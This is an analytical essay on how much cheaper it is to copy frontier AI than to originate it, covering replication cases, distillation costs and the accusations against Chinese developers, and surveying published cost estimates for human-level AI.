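Dennis's more moderate conclusion, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, is that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably still succeed, but will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He also points out that equipment can replace tacit knowledge. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

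Tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle in AI than it was for the bomb. Free software libraries now contain much of the know-how for splitting a model among chips, and a follower can run them without understanding every detail. Researchers also change employers, which Soviet and American bomb designers couldn't do, and an AI team can test an idea on a few chips in an afternoon.

The obstacle is largest where small tests are least useful. Meta's engineers, for example, had to learn during the OPT-175B run itself how to keep a large run stable. Buying better equipment doesn't remove the obstacle. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that even Iraq, which bought nuclear equipment more successfully than most, needed time to learn how to use it.

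### AlphaFold 2, o1 and the open-model lag

AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months with a program called RoseTTAFold. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general structure but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published in July 2021, on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

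On proteins from an international prediction contest, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, where 100% is a perfect match. A rough outline was therefore enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but not all of it. The academics who built RoseTTAFold trained it for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours, which is tiny by the standards of language models.

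Epoch AI estimates that the final training run used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's total. The comparison is uncertain because the estimate appears to use the V100's ordinary 16-bit speed. The chip also has faster circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, and if the team used them at the same fraction of their peak speed, the total would be about four times as high and would exceed AlphaFold 2's. Neither figure includes the experiments before the final run, so although the case is good evidence that copying can be fast, it is poor evidence of how much exploration copying saves.

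The case of reasoning models is similar. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed the first one, o1, which uses extra computing to work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months later, and other developers followed within months. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement, which would make the true gaps longer than those between releases.

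Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of its speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that teaching it to reason took little additional computing. The tenfold difference is therefore mostly between the base models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek could have made V3 just as efficient without knowing about o1. DeepSeek had also published the reinforcement learning method it used for R1 months before OpenAI announced o1, so it was well prepared to follow.

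Estimates for 2026 put the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI finds that this lag has stayed roughly constant even though the gap in training compute has grown. That is what you would expect if copying were helping open developers keep up.

It isn't proof, though. A new training run takes about three months, so a developer that started only when a rival released its model would have one month for everything else. Open developers must therefore be doing much of their own research before they see the model they end up matching. A benchmark lag also measures time, not money, and it may understate how far behind an open model is on tasks its developer didn't prepare for.

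### Whether followers spend less on experiments

If copying lets followers explore less, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu tested this prediction on the three companies for which they had estimated that share.

MiniMax, which is much smaller than OpenAI and further from the frontier, fits the idea that followers save by copying. Its final-run share was 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%. Z.ai was also a smaller company behind the frontier, with the same papers and rumours to learn from, but its share was only 12.3%, and that is probably an overestimate.

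The argument could still hold if MiniMax copied more than Z.ai. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs on a large scale, but there are signs that Z.ai did so too. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, though the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of copying, including Z.ai under its older name of Zhipu, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). None of this establishes whether either company was copying during the periods that the spending figures cover, which ended in June 2025 for Z.ai and September 2025 for MiniMax.

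Three companies are too few to settle the question, and the comparison has other problems. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be almost the same as Z.ai's. The OpenAI figure is also for an earlier year, and shares can change quickly. For example, development's share of Ai2's chip-hours doubled within one generation of models, and Ai2's distance from the frontier can't explain that change.

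The prediction could also fail even if copying works. A follower that saves $50 million by learning from a leader may spend the money on new experiments to try to overtake it. The final training run would then remain a small share of the follower's spending, even though each copied result cost less. A better test would track one company's spending before and after it gained access to a rival's methods, but no developer has published detailed enough accounts.

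### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation is a more direct way to save, because the follower learns from the leader's model and doesn't need the leader's recipe. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The answers can include worked solutions, code, and records of how the model used tools to finish a task. The follower can also use the leader's model to grade answers from its own model, or to write new tasks for reinforcement learning.

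Strict distillation uses the probability that the stronger model gave to every possible next token. Someone who buys access to a closed model usually gets only the finished text, but that is often enough.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI estimates that the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, or 4 billion in total. At $15 per million tokens, the price from the earlier discussion of RL environments, an outsider would pay $60,000 for that much text. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on it for one pass takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs roughly $1,200 at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Paying experts to write 800,000 worked solutions at $100 each would cost $80 million.

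The table gives the scores Epoch AI lists for R1 and its students on three tests. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school pupils, MATH is a set of somewhat easier problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
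| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but only a little over a third of its score on AIME. Its GPQA score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Judged on MATH alone, the student would seem nearly as good as R1 with a twenty-fifth of the active parameters.

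These students had also already been trained extensively. Alibaba says it trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the pre-training of the base model behind R1. Distillation saved the work of teaching the student to reason, but it relied on a base model that Alibaba had already trained at that scale.

Estimates of how much distillation saves overall vary widely. To match the GPQA scores of models trained without it, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training. To match MATH scores, they needed at least hundreds of times less. Epoch AI thinks a gain of several times is plausible across a broad range of abilities, but calls the evidence patchy. It points out that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one of the improvements,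 so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Epoch AI also treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled. People comparing answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters.

Such comparisons can overstate the student's abilities. Small models tend to do worse on questions that depend on remembering facts, and a developer may have trained a student for the benchmarks used to judge it. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

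A follower also depends on the leader to keep selling access. Developers can reserve their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers, leaving followers nothing to distil until a weaker version comes out. Copying answers also can't replace reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argues that a model needs large-scale practice of its own to reason well in many different settings.

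### Anthropic's accusations and China's reply

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resellers that controlled large networks of accounts.

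| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given. Those explanations would make good training data for a reasoning model. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

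Anthropic claims that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in "a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost", but doesn't say what fraction. The data itself would certainly have cost little. Lambert suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange, so MiniMax could have collected around 130 billion tokens. At $15 per million, they would cost about $2 million, compared with the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute in the year to September 2025. Lambert thinks this amount of data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

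By the same calculation, DeepSeek obtained only 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Grades and reasoning can be more useful per token than ordinary answers, but such a small volume is weak evidence that DeepSeek owed much of its progress to Claude.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that American agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued an advisory on 8 September accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Anthropic's own list of seven developers followed within days. The largest campaign on it was Alibaba's, with 151 million exchanges. ClawBeat reports that the methods included using stolen credit cards and buying transcripts of other people's conversations.

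China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the American claims were groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if the United States took action against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) report the statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times newspaper.

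Like the ministry, Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and it says developers routinely distil their own models. Fortune (2026) treats the dispute as partly about where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's main complaint is that the companies used false accounts and broke its terms of service, and the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address that.

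Outsiders can't check the account records Anthropic relies on. The company also has an interest in the outcome, since it has long supported export restrictions on China, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes. Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges isn't enough to work out how much a developer saved. EconoTimes similarly notes that the September figures don't measure how important distillation is to China's AI industry as a whole.

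### Whether copying can close a tenfold gap

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considered whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through better ideas, copied ideas and distillation. It concluded that copying probably narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

Its main reason is that many of these advantages are also available to the leader. A leader can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read the leader's, and it can hire researchers away by offering higher pay. If a new method makes everyone twice as efficient, the tenfold gap remains. Distillation is the exception, because a weaker developer gains much more from a stronger model's answers than a stronger developer gains from a weaker model's.

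Epoch AI also cites an economics paper on how companies benefit from each other's research, which found that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. That benefit is substantial, but market value is a very indirect measure of how much computing copying saves, so the figure adds little to the argument.

The strongest case against Epoch AI's view is that the savings multiply. If distillation cuts the computing a follower needs by a factor of four, and an efficient architecture and skipped experiments together cut it by another factor of two and a half, the follower can make up for a tenfold gap. Leaders may have access to the same architecture, but they don't always use it, as with Llama 3.1 405B. A company with plenty of chips has less reason to take risks to save them.

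Evidence from the past two years also gives the sceptics some support. Open developers have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the leaders with much less computing, which would be surprising if copying helped only a little. Epoch AI favours the explanation that the overall compute gap hasn't grown much either, but it acknowledges the limits of its evidence and doesn't rule out that a breakthrough like reasoning models could let a smaller developer catch up.

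Epoch AI is probably right about keeping level with the frontier. Some of the multiplied savings overlap, because a developer that distils already skips many of the experiments counted as a separate saving. Leaders can also use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has access to them. Matching one model is much easier, because that model stays the same while the follower works.

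### The follower's total

A simple calculation puts limits on the saving. Suppose an originator spends 100 units on research compute, of which 10 go to final runs and 90 to exploration, much like OpenAI in 2024. A follower pays for the same final runs but avoids a fraction s of the exploration:

follower's total = 10 + 90 × (1 − s)

| Exploration avoided | Exploration paid for | Total | Final-run share |
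|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| 30% | 63 | 73 | 14% |
| 60% | 36 | 46 | 22% |
| 90% | 9 | 19 | 53% |

The low and high ends of the range roughly reflect what the follower knows. Architecture tests made up at most 41% of Olmo 3's development, so a follower who has only the architecture might avoid about 30%. Avoiding 90% requires the recipe, the data and similar machines. A follower with a detailed technical report and a strong model to distil from would probably fall in between.

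The last column applies the calculation to the company accounts. If MiniMax and Z.ai would have had a 10% share without copying, MiniMax's 22.6% implies it avoided about 62% of the exploration, and Z.ai's 12.3% implies 21%. But the 90% interval for MiniMax without its video models is 6.4% to 23.5%, which is compatible with anything from no saving to a saving of almost two-thirds.

Staff costs reduce the proportional saving. Staff account for a quarter to a third of spending at several companies. If the originator also spends 40 units on staff, which is within that range, its total is 140. A follower with the same staff costs would spend 113, 86 or 59 units in the three cases, or 81%, 61% and 42% of the original. The middle case is close to Mansfield's 65%, but that is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. A follower that needs fewer researchers would save more.

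A follower with a tenth of the originator's money has a research budget of 10 units, and the final runs alone would use all of it. To leave anything for experiments, it has to make those runs cheaper as well as avoid exploration. If distillation and a more efficient architecture cut the cost of the final runs to a third, a follower that avoids 90% of the exploration would still spend 12.3 units. It would have to avoid about 93% to stay within budget. It could also wait a year for chips to become 1.38 times better value, which would reduce the 12.3 units to 8.9. But the originator would have had that year to build something better.

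## Estimates for human-level AI with the design taken as given

Several people have estimated what human-level AI would cost to build if the design, or at least its outline, were already known. Their answers range from the price of a gaming computer to trillions of dollars, partly because they assume different starting knowledge and use different criteria for success. Researchers disagree about what would count as human-level AI, so a result can't be checked against an agreed original the way a copy of DeepSeek-V3 can.

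### An Apollo programme for AI

One early estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do the full range of human mental work, appeared in about 2011 in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and human reasoning. The commenter estimated that the technical work would cost $1 billion to $100 billion and take 5 to 20 years. They compared it to Apollo, the American Moon programme, which they described as a 14-year effort costing about $170 billion in 2005 dollars. They thought a project on that scale could produce AGI in around a decade.

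The commenter assumed only that people understood the general design space of AGI, which is less than knowing its architecture. They argued that people had understood nuclear weapons and space travel in this general way long before they had the industry for either. The commenter didn't divide the money among research, staff and machines, and treated the dangers of AGI as a separate problem.

The post under discussion put the hardware cost of an artificial brain at about $200,000, assuming that engineers fully understood the brain's circuits and could build one from memristors, electronic parts that both store and process information. On these figures, development would cost 5,000 to 500,000 times as much as the first machine.

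Other users were unconvinced. One disputed the phrase "long before", pointing out that the first bomb test came only 11 years after Leo Szilard's 1934 patent on the nuclear chain reaction. Another objected that most people working on AGI had no idea how far they were from understanding the problem.

Apollo is a better comparison for building from a known design than for the situation in the comment. Its engineers knew the physics, rockets had already reached space, and everyone would know when they had succeeded. AGI researchers in 2011 had no working theory and no agreed test for success.

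### Biological anchors

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is far more detailed. TAI stands for transformative AI, which the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra's main scenarios assume that neural networks like those of 2020 would be enough if developers made them big enough and trained them for long enough. As Epoch AI notes, the framework treats computing as the key bottleneck. It therefore estimates the cost of the final training run and leaves out the costs of experiments, staff and data collection. Defenders reply that a company able to spend billions on one run could also afford the rest. That is plausible, but those costs would still add to the total.

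The formula for a training run is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of its own thinking. H is the horizon, roughly how many of those seconds pass before the model can learn whether it did well. P is the number of parameters, and K and α describe how many learning episodes a model of that size needs.

Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, because she thought the architectures of 2020 were less efficient than a brain. That implied about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses (connections between nerve cells). Her median estimate for the training run was about 10³¹ FLOP with short horizons and 10³⁸ with long ones. She thought the horizon length, H, could plausibly be anything from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

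With a one-second horizon, 10³¹ FLOP amounts to about 32 million years of experience. That much computation would cost $16 trillion on the same chip as in the earlier examples, at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Cotra did not expect anyone to pay that. She combined these scenarios with others based on a human lifetime, the genome and the whole of evolution, then estimated when cheaper chips, better methods and bigger budgets would make the training affordable. Her median estimate was the early 2050s.

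Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, checks Cotra's assumptions against what happened, using a 2025 comparison by John Crox. Cotra was close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her big error was expecting better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually tripled its efficiency each year. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing (the amount available multiplied by how efficiently methods use it) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a gap that compounds to about 230-fold over five years. Her error about methods matters a great deal for the cost of matching a capability, but not for the cost of repeating a strictly fixed design.

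A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, argues that the method was unsound from the start. The evolution scenario adds up the computing done by every animal brain in history, and more than 90% of it comes from nematode worms. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest scenarios cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible scenario barely changes the forecast. This is a weak defence of the method, and he concedes that the result may have been luck.

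The reply also argues that Cotra's model leaves out an important change. AI models now use much more computing while they answer, which moves part of the cost from training to deployment. A commenter under the reply doubts that this shift can go very far, because the extra computing soon costs more than hiring a person.

### Barak's trillions of parameters

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated the cost of a system that could work as an above-average employee in many remote jobs. To be deliberately optimistic, he assumed that existing language models only needed to be larger, and guessed that they would need at least 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters.

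A model with ten times as many parameters does ten times as much arithmetic per token and also needs about ten times as much text, so its training costs a hundred times as much. Barak started from $5 million for GPT-3, which he rounded to 0.1 trillion parameters. For a model with X trillion:

training cost ≈ $5 million × 100 × X²

That gives $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion. He thought a system costing more than $100 billion to train might never get built.

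He also estimated the running cost. People speak about 10,000 tokens an hour, but a model that reasons before it speaks and picks the best of several attempts might need 100,000 to 1 million. At 2022 prices, the smaller model would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour and the larger one $1,000 to $10,000. Few employers would pay the higher figures to replace a worker.

These figures exclude future improvements in chips, which would lower the cost. They also exclude experiments, the extra expense of managing very large clusters, and the problem of finding enough text. Reliability is another difficulty, because a model that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. Barak concluded that size alone wouldn't be enough, so his estimate is for a design he doubted would work.

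### A human-level AI on a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, assumes far more knowledge in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He supposes that people know how to build an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, and have spent about three years making the method more efficient. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could then run such an AI at human speed.

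His estimate starts with about 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what the card can do. He suspects that the true requirement is perhaps a hundred times lower, because a program can use the brain's methods without simulating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

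Memory is a weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the information might not fit under the revised limit, but Byrnes kept his headline probabilities.

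He estimates that training would take about 20 times as much computing as a year of running the system, because a person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer. That is 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or $100,000 at the prices used above. Another researcher, Jacob Cannell, told him that training would need about a thousand graphics cards instead of one, because of memory. Even if that multiplied the cost by a thousand, the run would cost $100 million, about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

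The $100,000 doesn't include the cost of discovering the method or of the three years spent refining it. Byrnes was asking what hardware would eventually be enough, so leaving these out is reasonable, but it makes his figure a poor estimate of what the first builder would spend.

### Ten conditions and a wage of $25 an hour

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) sets a much more demanding standard. Its AGI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must have deployed it on a large scale by 2043. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time. The paper estimates the probability of each necessary step, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded.

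| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
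| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Taking the design as given removes the first condition and perhaps the second. If it removes both, the product of the other eight is still only 1.7%. Also removing the condition on running cost raises it to 10%. On these numbers, making the system cheap enough to run is a bigger obstacle than finding the algorithm.

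The 16% depends on a very high estimate for the brain, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of that. They also expect chips to become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient in 15 years. At the prices used above, a system would cost $580,000 an hour to run at 10²⁰ operations a second and $6 an hour at 10¹⁵, Cotra's central estimate for the brain.

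Multiplying ten probabilities will nearly always give a small number, as the pair acknowledge. They say they avoided the usual mistake by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. But the conditions on regulation and war are about how the world would react, so the 0.4% is a poor guide to what a builder would have to pay.

### From brain operations to dollars

The simplest way to turn a brain estimate into a price is to assume that a machine learns as efficiently as a child:

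training FLOP = brain operations per second × seconds of training

Thirty years is about 950 million seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the training takes 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. At 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, that is 760,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.5 million at $2 each.

| Operations per second | Where the figure comes from | Cost of 30 years' training |
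|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper limit | $150,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Cotra's central estimate for the brain | $1.5 million |
| 10¹⁶ | Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model | $15 million |
| 10²⁰ | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low end | $150 billion |
| 10²¹ | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high end | $1.5 trillion |

A tenfold change in the first column changes the cost tenfold. The effect is larger in Cotra's formula, because a model that does more computing also has more parameters and needs more training data. If the data grow in proportion to the parameters, a model that performs ten times as many operations per second costs a hundred times as much to train.

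Rough estimates like this can work well when each input is nearly right, but one input here varies by a factor of ten million. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* calculates that if five inputs are each wrong by about a factor of two, the total is typically wrong by a factor of 4.6.

The assumption about learning is just as doubtful. Someone who read four words a second for 30 years without stopping would read about 3.8 billion words. DeepSeek-V3 trained on around 3,000 times as much text. The prices in the table apply only if somebody discovers a much more efficient way for AI to learn.

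The calculation also leaves out how long training would take. On 1,000 chips, the $1.5 million run would last about a month, but only if the machine could learn from many experiences at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that it could, because people acquire many skills by trying something, seeing the result and trying again. They therefore give their second condition only a 40% chance.

### How much work remains after the discovery

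Byrnes went further in "Foom and Doom" (2025). He expects someone to discover a simple, brain-like learning algorithm that is quite different from today's language models. Once it does anything impressive, he thinks it might take 0 to 30 person-years of research to make it far more capable than people. At $500,000 each, 30 person-years would cost $15 million.

The best argument for this view comes from the human brain. The same basic learning system lets one person become a surgeon and another a farmer, and no engineer has to adjust it for either job. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned the brain, but thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. If a full training run cost $100,000, the team could try a hundred versions for $10 million. No developer of frontier language models can do that many full-scale runs for that amount.

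Byrnes rejects the objection that evolution has already done the tuning. According to that objection, a newborn's brain is the product of something like millions of lifetimes of training, and engineers would have to reproduce much of that training before the cheap part began. However, nobody knows how many of the brain's details matter.

Language models support the view that tuning, data and infrastructure are most of the job. The transformer architecture has been public since 2017, and companies still spend billions of dollars a year improving what they build with it. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since then, the 2017 methods would need about 20,000 times as much computing as current ones for the same result. Most of Ai2's development computing for Olmo 3 went on things other than the architecture, which was already settled. A new learning algorithm might well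 need a similar period of refinement.

Byrnes would answer that this history concerns the wrong kind of algorithm. Developers pay experts to write examples and build thousands of RL environments because language models can't learn a new job on their own, as a person can. A system that learned like a person wouldn't need most of that material. The engineering effort would then reflect what language models lack, and be a poor guide to the cost of finishing a better system.

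For anything that resembles today's systems, the evidence clearly favours those who expect a lot of further work. Byrnes's view is hard to test until somebody finds the algorithm he has in mind. The brain proves that an efficient learner is possible, but not that engineers could finish one in 30 person-years. He also says the most likely way his hardware estimate could be badly wrong is that researchers will miss an important principle and make up for it with brute force. That would bring back large clusters and most of their costs.

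### The estimates beside late 2026

Apollo's budget no longer looks extravagant next to spending on AI. The program cost $170 billion over 14 years in 2005 dollars, or about $12 billion a year, which is roughly $20 billion at 2026 prices. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at about twice that rate, although much of it served customers. The company's total for the first nine months of the year is well within the LessWrong commenter's range of $1 billion to $100 billion, but this only weakly supports the estimate because almost any serious attempt would fall within so wide a range.

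The price of compute has fallen faster than Barak's formula suggests. Training a 10-trillion-parameter model on 200 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which costs $19 billion at the prices used here, rather than his $50 billion. If only 5.5% of the parameters were active for each token, as in DeepSeek-V3, the run would cost about $1.1 billion. Getting 200 trillion tokens of useful text would be harder than funding the run.

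Running costs have fallen even further. At $15 per million tokens, the price used earlier for Grok 4, Barak's 100,000 to 1 million tokens an hour would cost $1.50 to $15. This is below Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' limit of $25, but it satisfies their condition only if the model can do the work.

Whether current AI systems can do a person's work depends on the job and on who is judging. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, and were moving from tasks that take hours towards tasks that take a day. In September, OpenAI's agents still often needed help with tasks of several hours, and Anthropic was hiring quickly even though Claude wrote most of its code. By Barak's standard of a good remote worker, one could reasonably think these systems are close. They are much further from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' standard, which also requires cheap robots.

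Grok 4 took roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025. If methods had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the same result would have taken about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. This is above the median of about 10²⁸ in Cotra's lifetime scenario, but less than a hundredth of the 10³¹ in her short-horizon one. If systems like Grok 4 are already transformative, then the short-horizon figure was too high, but if they still fall well short, that is some evidence that a human lifetime's worth of computing was too low an estimate.
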